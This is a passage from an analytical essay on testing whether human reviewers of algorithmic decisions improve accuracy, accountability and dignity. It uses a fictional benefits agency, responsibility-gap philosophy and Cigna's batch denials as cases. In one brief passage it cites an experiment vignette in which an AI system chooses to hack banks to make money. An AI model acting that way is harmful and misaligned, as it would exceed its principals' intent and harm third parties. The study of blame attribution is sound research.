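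Imai and colleagues include regret because defendants with the same risk score can differ in what bail would achieve. One person would commit a crime only if released without bail, while another would do so either way. A score that only predicts behaviour after release can't tell them apart. The researchers say decision-makers should set the costs according to their own values, as the benefits agency must do with w. They also assume that they could see everything that influenced the judge. That is plausible in Utah, where judges made this first decision on paper without a hearing, but the assumption would fail in an office where reviewers telephone claimants.

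### Human and AI combinations in the laboratory

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested the common assumption that a human and an AI system together would beat either alone. They combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, measuring differences in standard deviations so that results from different tasks could be compared.

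On average, the combinations did better than humans alone (by 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (by 0.23). For tasks where people chose among fixed options, as a reviewer does, the loss was 0.27. Showing people an explanation or the system's confidence made no significant difference.

The effect of combining humans and AI depended heavily on which was more accurate alone. When humans were more accurate, the combination outperformed both by 0.46. When the AI was more accurate, adding a human lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest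 that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

The meta-analysis implies that review becomes harder to justify as the software overtakes the reviewer. AI systems have improved greatly since mid-2023, so the experiments probably understate how many tasks software now does better than reviewers. Wilson and colleagues also infer that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes, which goes a little too far. If a better model raises its own accuracy from 73% to 90% and the accuracy of human and model together from 69% to 85%, adding the human lowers accuracy by five points instead of four, but the decisions have still improved.

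The results varied greatly between experiments, and many participants were online workers who had only the information given to the AI. A reviewer who has evidence the model never received, such as a payslip, has an advantage that most of them lacked.

### Should agencies have to prove that oversight works?

Green thinks the policy of human oversight rests on an untested assumption. Governments adopt algorithms because they expect them to predict better than staff, then ask the same staff to check the predictions. Green points out that judging whether a prediction is sound can be harder than making one, particularly if staff can't see how the software works. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

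His example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. The court upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score has to change some sentences to improve sentencing, just as a reviewer has to change some decisions to improve them.

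Green also argues that human oversight makes people comfortable with algorithms they would otherwise reject. If so, comparing the same model with and without a reviewer can miss the largest effect of the review. Without a human check, the agency might never have bought a model that is wrong 100 times a month.

His remedy would require an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and to show that staff can oversee it and that it improves their decisions. The agency would test the arrangement on members of the public in a laboratory, then on practitioners, and keep monitoring it after launch. It would publish its justification and could not use the algorithm until the public or an elected body had approved it.

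Green may be too pessimistic about reviewers. The hotline workers in Allegheny County overrode many mistaken scores, as he acknowledges, and a tenth of the bail judges beat their algorithm. Vaccaro and colleagues don't conclude that combining humans and AI is a bad idea. They point out that in most experiments the human and the AI each made the complete decision, and that only three tested a fixed division of labour, in which each did a separate part. The average from those three was positive, though far too uncertain to rely on. Green himself regards the possible improvement as an open empirical question.

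These objections weaken his pessimism more than his proposal. If only a minority of reviewers help, and credentials and override rates don't identify them, an agency needs evidence about its own staff. That evidence is hard to get before launch because people may behave differently when nothing is at stake. An agency could reduce this problem with a trial period in which the old process still decides every case, while reviewers assess the model's recommendations on the same files and an expert checks the recommendations they reject.

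### When to remove the reviewer

An agency whose reviewer fails the test has options other than simply removing her. It can look for a type of file she reviews well and give her only those. Suppose 16 of A's 20 correct rejections concern back wages, but only 6 of her 30 mistaken ones do. If she reviewed only back-wage files, she would prevent 16 wrongful stops and cause 6 wrongful payments, and the threshold for w would fall from 1.5 to about 0.4. The agency should confirm such a pattern on new files, since a search through enough categories will turn up one that looks good by chance. It could also replace her with B, or stop using the model. Green would usually stop using the model, because he wants decisions to stay with humans unless research shows that an algorithm helps. He accepts mainly or solely algorithmic decisions only where the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little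 discretion, and he warns that too much human involvement in those cases could make decisions worse.

The agency could reach that point by improving its model. Suppose it has set w at 5. A's review is currently worthwhile, because the 20 wrongful stops she prevents count as much as 100 wrongful payments, and she causes only 30. Then the engineers cut the model's wrong recommendations from 100 a month to 10. If A keeps rejecting the same shares of right and wrong recommendations as before, she will prevent 2 wrongful stops and cause 33 wrongful payments, so her review will be worthwhile only if w is above 16.5. On the same assumption, B would prevent 4 or 5 wrongful stops and cause 5 or 6 wrongful payments, which is worthwhile if w is above about 1.2.

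If B is not available and A cannot be trained to do better, the agency will make better decisions without a human reviewer. It may still need one for accountability or dignity, or because the law requires one, but it could no longer claim that the reviewer was there to catch mistakes.

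## Accountability: testing what the responsible person knows and may decide

An agency that keeps reviewer A although she improves nothing may say that she is there to take responsibility. It might want her to explain cancellations to claimants, take the blame for wrongful ones, or adopt each decision as her own. She may be able to do one of these but not the others, so an examiner has to find out which one the agency means.

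### The hiring manager and the accredited system

*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) separates these senses of responsibility with the story of Herbert, a fictional executive who has the final say on hiring. Herbert interviews the candidates and offers the job to Abigail. Another candidate, April, complains that he rejected her because of her ethnicity, and a panel finds Herbert responsible for discrimination.

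The panel may mean that Herbert is answerable, because he made the decision and can explain it. It may mean that he deserves blame, because he knew what he was doing, had control over it and has no excuse. (Kozlovski calls this "accountability", but "liability to blame" is less confusing, since accountability often includes giving explanations.) Or it may mean that the decision reflects Herbert's own values and shows him to be someone who discriminates. Philosophers call this attributability.

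Kozlovski then borrows a variation from a 2022 paper by Baum and others. Herbert's company gives him software that recommends which applicants to exclude. The software is biased against Black women, but Herbert has good reason to think it is fair because it is accredited. It gives no reasons for its recommendations. Herbert follows its recommendation and excludes April.

Kozlovski concludes that Herbert is no longer directly responsible in any of the three senses. He doesn't deserve blame, because he couldn't know that he was discriminating. He can explain why he trusted the software but not why it rejected April, which makes him little more than a messenger. The rejection also shows nothing about his values. But April has suffered the same discrimination as before.

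Herbert is excused only as long as his belief in the software is reasonable. If the software has excluded all 30 Black women who applied this year and he has seen the lists, he should have asked questions. His excuse also doesn't cover anyone else, so April can ask the person who accredited the system and the person at the company who bought it what they checked.

At a benefits agency, answerability matters most because claimants need reasons for a decision whether or not anyone did something wrong. Blame matters only after a mistake. An examiner can usually leave attributability aside, since case files are poor evidence of a reviewer's character.

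### Four responsibility gaps

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that the term "responsibility gap" covers four different problems. The examples in the table apply the paper's definitions to the fictional benefits agency.

| Gap | What is missing | Example at the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame for a harm | The engineers, the director and the reviewer all took reasonable care, and none of them could have foreseen the error |
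| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions and reasons to one another | The reviewer can't tell a colleague why she confirmed a recommendation |
| Public accountability | Officials who explain their conduct to a public body that can question and judge them | A contractor wrote the rule that treats back wages as regular income and won't disclose it to a tribunal |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and motivated to fulfil it | The engineers regard wrongful stops as the reviewers' problem |

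These gaps existed before learning software. Bureaucracies have long had the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an outcome that nobody clearly deserves the blame. But Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think AI makes the problem worse, partly because the people involved can't see how the system works. In public agencies, software has also moved discretion from caseworkers to programmers and data analysts, whose work the public rarely sees.

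Simpson and Müller, whom Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, argue that a gap in culpability can be acceptable. Bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being to blame, and society accepts this if engineers have made the risk as low as is technically feasible, both for each person and overall. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but object that nobody has yet established what reasonable care means for AI, as engineers have for bridges.

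*Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes* (2023) concludes that AI systems don't undermine our practice of holding people responsible, because we can appropriately treat even a sophisticated system as an object and not as someone to resent. That is a good reason not to blame the software, but it doesn't guarantee that some human meets the conditions for blame.

The benefits agency can probably accept wrongly stopping a few payments when nobody deserves blame. It has less excuse for stopping a payment when nobody can explain why, because it can wait until somebody can give the reasons.

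### A test in four steps

The examiner first asks the agency for the name of a person, not a team. One cancellation may yield several names, such as the reviewer who confirmed it, the manager who set her caseload and the director who chose to run the model. The examiner records what each of them answers for and then interviews them separately. If the director thinks that the reviewer answers for the model's known faults, and the reviewer thinks that the director does, the agency has a gap. (The tracing condition likewise requires someone who understands that others may rightly hold them to account.)

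The second step is to check what each person knew, or could have found out, about the system and the case, and when. If the auditor warned all reviewers on 3 March that the model misreads back wages, a reviewer who confirmed such a case in February has an excuse that she would not have in April. Almost anyone could find out almost anything with enough time, so a fair standard is what a conscientious person in the same post could have learned with the same hours and access. If that is very little, the examiner should find out who set those limits.

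A reviewer doesn't always need to know how the model reached its recommendation. Baum and others argue that software should give reasons for its advice, as a human expert would. But Santoni de Sio, whom Kozlovski quotes, considers explainable algorithms neither necessary nor sufficient for closing responsibility gaps. For example, if the agency's reviewer has the payslips and knows the benefit rules, she can justify a cancellation without knowing the model's reasoning. She needs the model's reasons mainly when she has no evidence of her own.

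In the third step, the examiner checks that the person could refuse, that a refusal took effect, and that it left her no worse off. The examiner can settle the first two points by tracing past rejections to the payment records, as in the test of impact. To check the third, the examiner can compare the appraisals and workloads of reviewers who often reject recommendations with those of reviewers who seldom do. If nobody has ever rejected a recommendation, the agency can stage a rejection on a copied file. The formal rules are not enough, because, as *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) points out, a person can keep the final decision while the software influences what she notices and how confident she feels. Refusals can also have no effect even when nobody overrules them. In the study by Faas and colleagues, tutors gave weekly feedback, but the lecturer used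 it to update the AI learning assistant only once.

Finally, the examiner asks the reviewer to justify some of her past decisions. The examiner might choose ten confirmations at random and add a few that turned out to be wrong. For each one, the reviewer gets the file as it stood on the day and has to explain why stopping the payment was right. A better answer than Herbert's "The model recommended it" would be that the claimant started full-time work on 1 May and that the payslip on page 4 puts her income above the limit.

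People easily find reasons for what they have already done, so the examiner should compare the reviewer's answers with the notes and the system's log. If the reviewer cites a payslip she never opened, she found that reason afterwards. A sincere reason can also be a bad one, so the examiner has to check each answer against the evidence and the rules. In Faas and colleagues' drone experiment, participants could say why they had chosen an action, although their results showed that they found the task difficult.

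Sometimes the rules leave more than one reasonable choice. Kozlovski gives the example of a system that recommends patient A for an organ when there are good reasons to choose either A or B. If the only reason the system displays is A's age, the doctor can say something in favour of A but can't explain why A should come before B. To do that, she would need to know what trade-offs the designers built in. Most decisions about entitlement to benefits aren't like this, but a decision to delay a cancellation because of hardship might be. For such decisions, the examiner should accept that another choice would also have been reasonable, and check that the reviewer can say how she weighed the reasons on each side.

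### Who answers for the 80 wrongful stops?

Reviewer A passes the first step because her name is on every confirmation. In nine minutes she might spend two on the recommendation, three on the payslips, three on the claimant's letters and one on a note. This time is enough for her to answer for a simple file, but not for one with 40 pages of bank statements.

Last month she let 80 wrongful stops through. Suppose the examiner rechecks those files and finds that in 30 of them the mistake was visible on a page that A had time to read. In 15, the evidence was there but would have taken 25 minutes to find. In the other 35, the evidence was missing because the agency's computer system doesn't pass on payslips from some employers.

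A is accountable for the 30 decisions and has to explain why she confirmed them, though she may not deserve much blame if she was about fifty files into the day when she reviewed most of them. If the agency knew from a seeded-error test that she misses four errors in five, and neither trained nor replaced her, it shares the blame.

The manager who set the caseload is responsible for the 15. He could have foreseen them with simple arithmetic. If 100 of the month's 1,000 files need 25 minutes each, the reviewer needs almost 27 more hours than she has. He can't reasonably blame A for not working faster.

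For the 35, A could not have known better unless the gap in the file was obvious and she had a way to request the payslip. The person to ask is whoever decided which documents reviewers receive. That person may be a programmer who didn't think of the choice as a decision about anyone's benefits. If the agency can't name that person, or a contractor refuses to explain the choice, there is a public accountability gap.

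The director answers for all 80 in a different sense, because she decided to run a model that is wrong one time in ten and to rely on a reviewer who catches a fifth of its errors. If she saw the test results, she could expect about 80 wrongful stops every month. Her responsibility doesn't reduce A's, because A has to explain why she confirmed a particular file, while the director has to explain why the agency works this way.

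### Answering for decisions without changing them

In a month when the model makes no mistakes, a careful reviewer who reads 1,000 files will confirm all 1,000 recommendations. Her override rate is zero, and so is her counterfactual impact, because the same people would have lost their benefits without her. But she can tell any of them why. A second reviewer who confirmed the same recommendations without opening a file would produce identical outcomes and figures, but couldn't explain any of the decisions. Impact therefore can't be a criterion for accountability.

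The careful reviewer can be responsible for the cancellations even if her review changes none of them. Responsibility normally requires a causal connection with the outcome as well as knowledge, as Faas and colleagues point out. She has that connection because no payment stops until she confirms, just as a judge authorises a search by signing a warrant that any other judge would have signed. Her counterfactual impact is zero only compared with an arrangement in which the software acts alone.

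The reviewer's causal connection to the outcome is weaker if the software automatically stops payments unless she objects, because she contributes only by failing to object. She can still answer for that, provided she knew about the case, looked at it and had time to intervene.

A reviewer can also have a large impact but be hard to hold to account. If she rejects 45 wrong recommendations a month and writes only "didn't seem right" on each, she prevents a lot of harm but gives a tribunal no reasoning to examine.

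### Does blame require the power to decide otherwise?

The third step of the test requires that the reviewer could have refused. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt challenged the intuitive principle that nobody deserves blame for something she could not avoid. In his best-known example, Black wants Jones to do a certain thing and will force the decision only if Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never acts. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems as much to blame as if Black had not been there.

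A similar case could arise at the agency if a manager secretly set the system to turn every rejection into a confirmation. A reviewer who doesn't know this might see proof that a claimant is entitled to his money, but press "confirm" because she dislikes him. She would deserve blame even though he would have lost the money whichever button she pressed. This case is easier than Frankfurt's because she could at least have tried to reject the recommendation, whereas Black would have stopped Jones from even deciding to refuse.

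Frankfurt's critics ask how Black can tell what Jones is about to decide. If some earlier sign guarantees the decision, something had already determined it, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone is responsible for such a decision. If the sign doesn't guarantee the decision, Jones could still have decided otherwise.

Failures to act raise a further difficulty. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted their two conditions from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of responsibility. Fischer and Ravizza describe a man who sees a child drowning and can't be bothered to help. Unknown to him, sharks would have stopped him from reaching the child. He is to blame for not trying, but it seems wrong to blame him for failing to save the child. A reviewer who carelessly misses an error is in a similar position if her manager would have reinstated the cancellation had she reversed it.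 She is to blame for her carelessness, but it is much less clear that she is to blame for the claimant's loss.

So a person may deserve blame without having had the power to change the outcome, but an institution should still insist that reviewers have that power. Jones knows nothing about Black, but reviewers soon notice when their rejections have no effect, and may then confirm recommendations only because rejecting them is pointless. Frankfurt accepted that people are not responsible for an act if they did it only because they could not have done otherwise. An examiner can't directly observe whether a reviewer confirmed for this reason, but if the reviewer was free to refuse, her confirmation is at least some evidence that she agreed.

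The reviewer's authority also matters to the claimant. People usually ask for reasons because they hope somebody will change the decision if the reasons are bad. A reviewer who can explain a cancellation perfectly but can't reverse it, or send it to someone who can, is of very little help to them.

### Is naming someone enough?

Kozlovski disagrees with those who think that even an arbitrary choice of the responsible person may be enough, as long as it is clear. He discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Arizona in 2018, and argues that Uber could not have met the tracing condition by arbitrarily designating the safety driver or a software engineer as responsible. The person also needs suitable training, and the system must make it feasible for them to act on their responsibility.

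The disagreement is partly about the word "arbitrary". A hospital rota is arbitrary in that one doctor is in charge on Tuesday only because it is her turn, but it works because every doctor on the rota has the training and the authority. If an organisation picked someone from the staff directory and gave that person neither training nor authority, the assignment would be clear but useless. Even people who accept arbitrary assignments usually want the responsible person to understand what the system will do, which excludes most staff.

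Whether assigning responsibility works also depends on the kind of responsibility. A law that makes a system's owner pay for any harm doesn't make the owner able to explain a decision. An organisation can't make someone blameworthy by naming her in advance, although it can give her a duty that she may later neglect.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the danger of assigning responsibility without control. A "moral crumple zone" is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, and so protects the system, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of the paper's examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps that supplied cooling water, and newspapers blamed human error. But a valve had jammed open, and the control room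 had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators inferred it from another tank, which misled them because it stayed full.

Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the technicians could learn of the fault only from patients who reported pain, and that a months-long investigation had identified the manufacturer as responsible before the story became public. She expects moral crumple zones to form mainly right after a highly publicised accident. An agency should therefore settle who is responsible for what before a scandal creates pressure to find someone to blame.

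The Uber driver is a less sympathetic example, because she was allegedly watching her phone. But the software had failed to recognise a pedestrian crossing the road, and Uber's self-driving mode disabled the car's own automatic braking. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, add that the system first warned the driver 0.2 seconds before the impact and that she bore the criminal liability. A person in a moral crumple zone may well have done something wrong, but once people have blamed her, they may stop looking for anyone else at fault.

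Ben Wagner's *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019), which introduced the term "quasi-automation", addresses the same problem. It proposes criteria for deciding whether people in automated processes have meaningful agency, including the time, qualifications, information and support they have, and their authority to change the decision. An examiner can check most of these before anything has gone wrong. Reviewer A might do well on qualifications and authority but badly on time and information, which would be a reason to reject a contract that made her liable for every stop she confirms.

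### Whom people blame

Experiments can show how people distribute blame but can't establish who deserves it. In one scenario from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), an AI system told a human to make money, and the human independently decided to hack banks. In another version, the human gave the instruction and the AI chose to do the hacking. Participants attributed more causality and blame to whichever one did the hacking, and judged it better able to foresee the result. This is only weak evidence that people will blame a reviewer who presses "confirm", because the hacker both chose the crime and carried it out, while a reviewer only carries out what the software has recommended.

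The same paper cites an earlier experiment by Stuart and Kneer, in which people blamed a system less than they blamed a human or a corporation for the same decision. If people are reluctant to blame software, they may find it easier to blame a nearby human.

Overseers may see their own responsibility quite differently. In the drone experiment, participants with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash, and also thought they had known less and contributed less to causing it. Their ratings of the developer's responsibility didn't change significantly. It is unclear whether their ratings of the AI's responsibility changed, because the abstract reports no change and the results section reports a significant one. In every condition, participants held the AI and the developer about equally responsible. Faas and colleagues find this troubling, since on most philosophical accounts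 a computer system can't be morally responsible.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that people can feel more responsible when they share work with an AI system than with a colleague. In its first study, participants imagined assessing loan applications with one or the other and, after an unfavourable outcome, rated their own responsibility from 0 to 100. The hypothesis is compatible with the drone experiment, because a loan officer who has a real choice and no human colleague to share the blame may feel more responsible, while an overseer with only one available button feels less responsible.

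These feelings matter because a reviewer who doesn't feel responsible has less reason to open the file. But they are a poor substitute for the four steps, because a careless reviewer may feel nothing about the 30 wrongful stops she could have detected, and a conscientious one may feel guilty even about the 35 she had no way to detect.

### Responsibility against explainability

Chiodo and colleagues argue that involving the human more deeply does not always make it easier to hold her to account. They model a decision process as a machine that sometimes stops to consult an "oracle", a standard idea in the theory of computation, with a human as the oracle. A consultation counts as a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible results.

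They distinguish three arrangements on this basis. In trivial monitoring, the machine makes no real queries, and the human can only let it continue or stop it. In endpoint action, the machine makes one real query at the end and gives the human's answer as its result. In involved interaction, the machine and the human may exchange questions and answers any number of times. A route planner could offer a driver one route to accept or refuse, offer several to choose from, or work out the journey with her step by step. This standard seems too harsh on the agency's reviewer. It makes her look like a trivial monitor because she can only accept or refuse one recommendation, but the claimant keeps the money if she refuses.

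Chiodo and colleagues describe what they call an unavoidable trade-off between these arrangements. In involved interaction, every real query reveals something about what the machine is doing, which breaks one large black box into several smaller ones and makes the process easier to explain. But as the exchanges accumulate, it becomes harder to tell which answer or machine step led to a bad result. With one human decision at the end, it is easy to see what the human contributed but hard to see why the machine recommended what it did.

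That is stronger than their argument supports. They define the arrangements mathematically, but they argue for the trade-off informally, without a measure of either explainability or responsibility. Its severity also depends on the number of queries. If the reviewer had to answer three yes-or-no questions about a file for the agency's model, an examiner could run the model with all eight combinations of answers and see which answer changed the outcome. With 20 questions there would be more than a million combinations. The trade-off also affects blame more than answerability, because a reviewer who can't tell which of her answers decided the outcome may still be able to justify every one of them.

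Chiodo and colleagues suggest that courts could learn from British cases about mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, when nobody can isolate the cause of a harm. Some workers had inhaled asbestos fibres while working for several employers, and nobody could prove which exposure had caused the disease. In 2006, the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to its share of the exposure. If a claimant's payments were wrongly stopped, a court might similarly divide compensation between the agency and the company that supplied its model, but she would still need one of them to explain why the payments stopped.

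## Dignity: testing whether anyone attended to the person's case

Suppose the benefits agency stops a claimant's payments because she is no longer entitled to them, and its director can explain exactly why. Nobody read the two pages she wrote about her new job and her divorce. Some people think the agency wronged her, even though the most careful review would have reached the same decision. This wrong wouldn't show up in the error figures, so an examiner needs to know what it consists of before looking for it.

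### What the wrong might be

One answer is that the agency treated the claimant only as an example of a type. Aristotle held that general rules can't deal rightly with everything people do. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer calls the alternative to deciding by general rules "particularised" justice, and German lawyers call it *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, justice in the particular case. Collecting more data about each claimant doesn't provide this kind of justice. If the agency's model used 40 facts about each claimant instead of ten, two claimants with the same 40 facts would still get the same recommendation, because the model would base both recommendations on data from earlier claimants like them.

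*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) links this complaint to "recognition dignity", which requires respect for what is particular about each person. An official can show that respect and still decide against someone.

A different complaint is that nobody listened to what the claimant had to say. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) quotes the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw's view that people need to explain and justify what they do, and that taking away the opportunity denies their self-worth. An official could study the claimant's file for an hour without letting her speak, or listen to her for an hour and then treat her the same as everyone else who has a new job.

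It may also be morally wrong that no human made the decision their own. If a reviewer confirms the recommendation without looking at it, nobody has judged that this woman should lose her income. A sympathetic adviser who heard her whole story would not fix that, because the adviser did not make the decision.

### The comparison with weapons

The fullest argument that someone must take responsibility for the decision comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, take this argument from the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who thinks that even enemies in war must acknowledge each other as persons. He argues that when an autonomous weapon attacks, there is in a sense "no one who decides" whether the target should live or die, and that this is disrespectful.

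Susanne Burri replies that a lion isn't inconsiderate when it hunts, and that a robot following its algorithms isn't disrespectful either. Amoroso and Tamburrini object that this reduces killing to a check on whether the target is legitimate and leaves out any judgment about the value of a life. The lion is also a poor comparison because the complaint is against the people who sent the robot, and someone who set a lion on a prisoner would be disrespecting the prisoner.

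In war, a dignity argument can justify little more than requiring a human to give final approval, since a soldier can't invite the target to comment before firing. A benefits agency can invite comments, so it has less excuse for requiring only final approval, which a reviewer who presses "confirm" 1,000 times a month already provides. But the agency can usually pay back money it wrongly withheld, which makes it easier to defend leaving some decisions to software.

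A human decision doesn't guarantee dignity. In 2006 the German Constitutional Court struck down a provision that allowed the state to shoot down a hijacked plane in certain circumstances, even though humans would have given the order. Huq cites the judgment as an application of the principle that the state must not treat people as objects.

### Would a human official do any better?

Huq concludes that concerns like these don't justify a general legal right to a human decision. He points out that officials generalise too. A caseworker who has seen 500 claimants with irregular hours has a type in mind when she opens the next file, and good judgment often depends on sound generalisations. An agency can also supply its software with evidence about the individual, and a human can rely on statistics.

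He does accept that the two kinds of evidence can differ, and adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver is blue 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue now because it usually is. A friend walks past and sees that it is blue. Both are right, but only the friend would have believed something else if the screen had been another colour.

A reviewer who confirms everything because the model is right nine times out of ten is in the owner's position. She will be right about 900 claimants, but no fact about any of them could have changed her decision. A claimant who reports her income honestly has an obvious interest in that report affecting the decision, so Huq seems too quick to doubt that individuals have a reason to object when it can't. He thinks the problem matters mainly to the state, because a penalty that doesn't depend on what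 someone did can't deter anyone.

This argument supports paying attention to the claimant's own evidence, but software might be able to do that too. According to *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022), a more specific difference is that fully automated decisions usually take no account of further information about the person. But software no longer has to work from a fixed set of database fields. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada for software that would read hearing transcripts and documents in unemployment cases and recommend a ruling. If software can take in anything a claimant says, the case for a human has to rest on the value of being heard by a person, or of having a person take responsibility for the decision.

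Huq suspects that this wish for a human may be little more than an aesthetic preference, and that today's children may grow up to find machine decisions unremarkable. He also argues that a machine may sometimes serve dignity better. In a crowded welfare office, a claimant may have to describe her failings to a powerful stranger who ranks her in a hurry and may dislike her. Human discretion also leaves room for prejudice. Starting in 2005, the US Supreme Court gave federal judges more freedom over sentencing. Differences between judges' sentences then rose sharply, and some studies found that racial disparities did too.

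*AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2023) criticises the common premise that human decisions are so flawed that machines must be an improvement. It argues that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. Huq's argument isn't quite that crude, and he is right that contact with an official can be humiliating. Many claimants would reasonably prefer an accurate machine to an official who barely looks up, but agencies are seldom limited to those two options, because an accurate model and an official who listens can work on the same case. The risk of humiliation is a better reason to let claimants decide whether to speak to an official than to deny them the opportunity.

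Another objection is that attention is only a courtesy if the person giving it has no power over the decision, like the caseworker who telephones every claimant but can't stop a cancellation. The agency could meet this objection by sending her notes to the reviewer before the reviewer decides, as long as the notes could change the outcome.

Huq raises a harder version of this objection for cases where the law fixes in advance which facts count. If a benefit ends on a child's eighteenth birthday, nothing the family says about hardship can extend it. The recorded date of birth may be wrong, so it is worth checking. Once the facts are settled, though, plainly explaining that the law leaves no choice is more respectful than holding a hearing as if the outcome could change.

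Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, also concludes that the right has failed on every ground offered for it, including dignity. He proposes involving humans before, after and above the loop, along with other legal means of contesting decisions. These arguments concern what the law should guarantee, and an agency that justifies its reviewer on the ground that she gives claimants a hearing still has to show that she does.

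### Signs of individual attention

An examiner can't observe respect, but she can look for signs that someone attended to the person's case. The criteria for assessing dignity are far less developed than those for assessing errors. She should draw her sample from claimants who lost their money. In recruitment, the ICO found cursory rejections that a sample of successful candidates would have missed.

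**Did the reviewer open and read the file?** A log can show that she opened it. To find out whether she read it, the examiner can check her notes for something that appears only in the claimant's letter. The examiner can also copy a closed file and add a circumstance to the letter, such as a request for large print because the claimant is losing his sight. Unlike a seeded error, this doesn't make the recommendation wrong, so the reviewer should still confirm the recommendation, but if she has read the letter, she should also arrange for large print.

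**Could the reviewer consider facts the model never received?** Suppose a hospital letter explains why a claimant missed an appointment. The examiner checks whether the reviewer has a place to record this, whether the rules allow her to count it, and whether she can phone if the letter is unclear. If she can only choose from the codes that the model also uses, she can't record the claimant's explanation.

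**Could the claimant speak before the decision?** The examiner compares the date of the agency's notice, the deadline for a reply and the date the reviewer confirmed the decision. If claimants have 14 days to reply but the reviewer confirms on day three, they haven't had a real opportunity to respond. Contesting the decision afterwards may recover the money, but it doesn't give them a hearing beforehand. If a claimant had a fair chance to reply and chose not to, the case doesn't count as a failure.

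**Does the written answer address what the claimant said?** A letter that the agency could send to the next claimant by changing only the name doesn't address what either of them said. In a better letter, the agency might acknowledge that the claimant's work hours will fall in June, explain that it can count only May's income, and tell her when to reapply. It doesn't have to discuss her divorce unless that affects her claim.

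Software can now write a well-tailored letter, so such a letter is no longer good evidence that somebody thought about the case. Under the Nevada plan that AUSPUBLAW describes, the software would supply its own analysis, and a human referee who agreed would sign and issue the decision. If the referee disagreed, she would revise the document and the state's employment department would investigate the discrepancy, which gives a busy referee a reason to agree. An examiner should look for notes the reviewer made before she saw the draft, or for changes she made to it. The examiner can also ask her to justify the decision, as in the test for accountability, to find out whether she took it as her own.

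The agency owes each claimant individual attention, so a high average isn't enough to pass. If 27 of 30 sampled files show that attention, the agency ignored three people. Even if all 30 do, the share of all claimants who were ignored could be as high as about 10%.

### What time per case can show

Time records are easy to collect, but they can only rule attention out. Most adults read roughly 250 words a minute, so an 800-word letter in a case file takes about three minutes. A reviewer who had the file open for 20 seconds didn't read the letter. If she had it open for nine minutes, she may have read every word, studied only the payslips, or left her desk.

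An average review time doesn't show whether every file was reviewed. The agency's reviewer has nine minutes a file on average, but she would also average nine minutes if she spent 18 on half the files and none on the other half. A very low average is more informative, because it limits how many people can have had a proper review. If the average is 30 seconds and nobody can take in a file in less than three minutes, at most one file in six got that long.

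The examiner also has to find out what work the recorded time covers. A ruling in Nevada now takes three hours, and the state wants to reduce that to five minutes. Five minutes might be enough for a referee who had held the hearing herself, but a referee who hadn't would need more than half an hour just to read the transcript of a one-hour hearing.

### Cigna's batch denials

Time per case is central to the allegations against Cigna, an American health insurer. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023), in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims*, used internal documents and former executives' accounts to report that the company's doctors rejected claims without opening patients' files. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor told them. The company used a process called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") to check whether claims met certain requirements. Patients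 who later sued alleged that doctors then signed off on large numbers of denials.

Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to ProPublica reporting summarised in Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat*. If a doctor needs at least a minute to open a file and take anything in, they can have done so for at most 2% of the requests, or about 6,000.

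Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports that the lawsuit also alleges one medical director rejected 60,000 claims in a single month. Even if she spent 160 working hours only on those claims, she would have had less than ten seconds for each. This estimate would hold even if the 1.2 seconds measured only the final click, because it is based on the number of denials.

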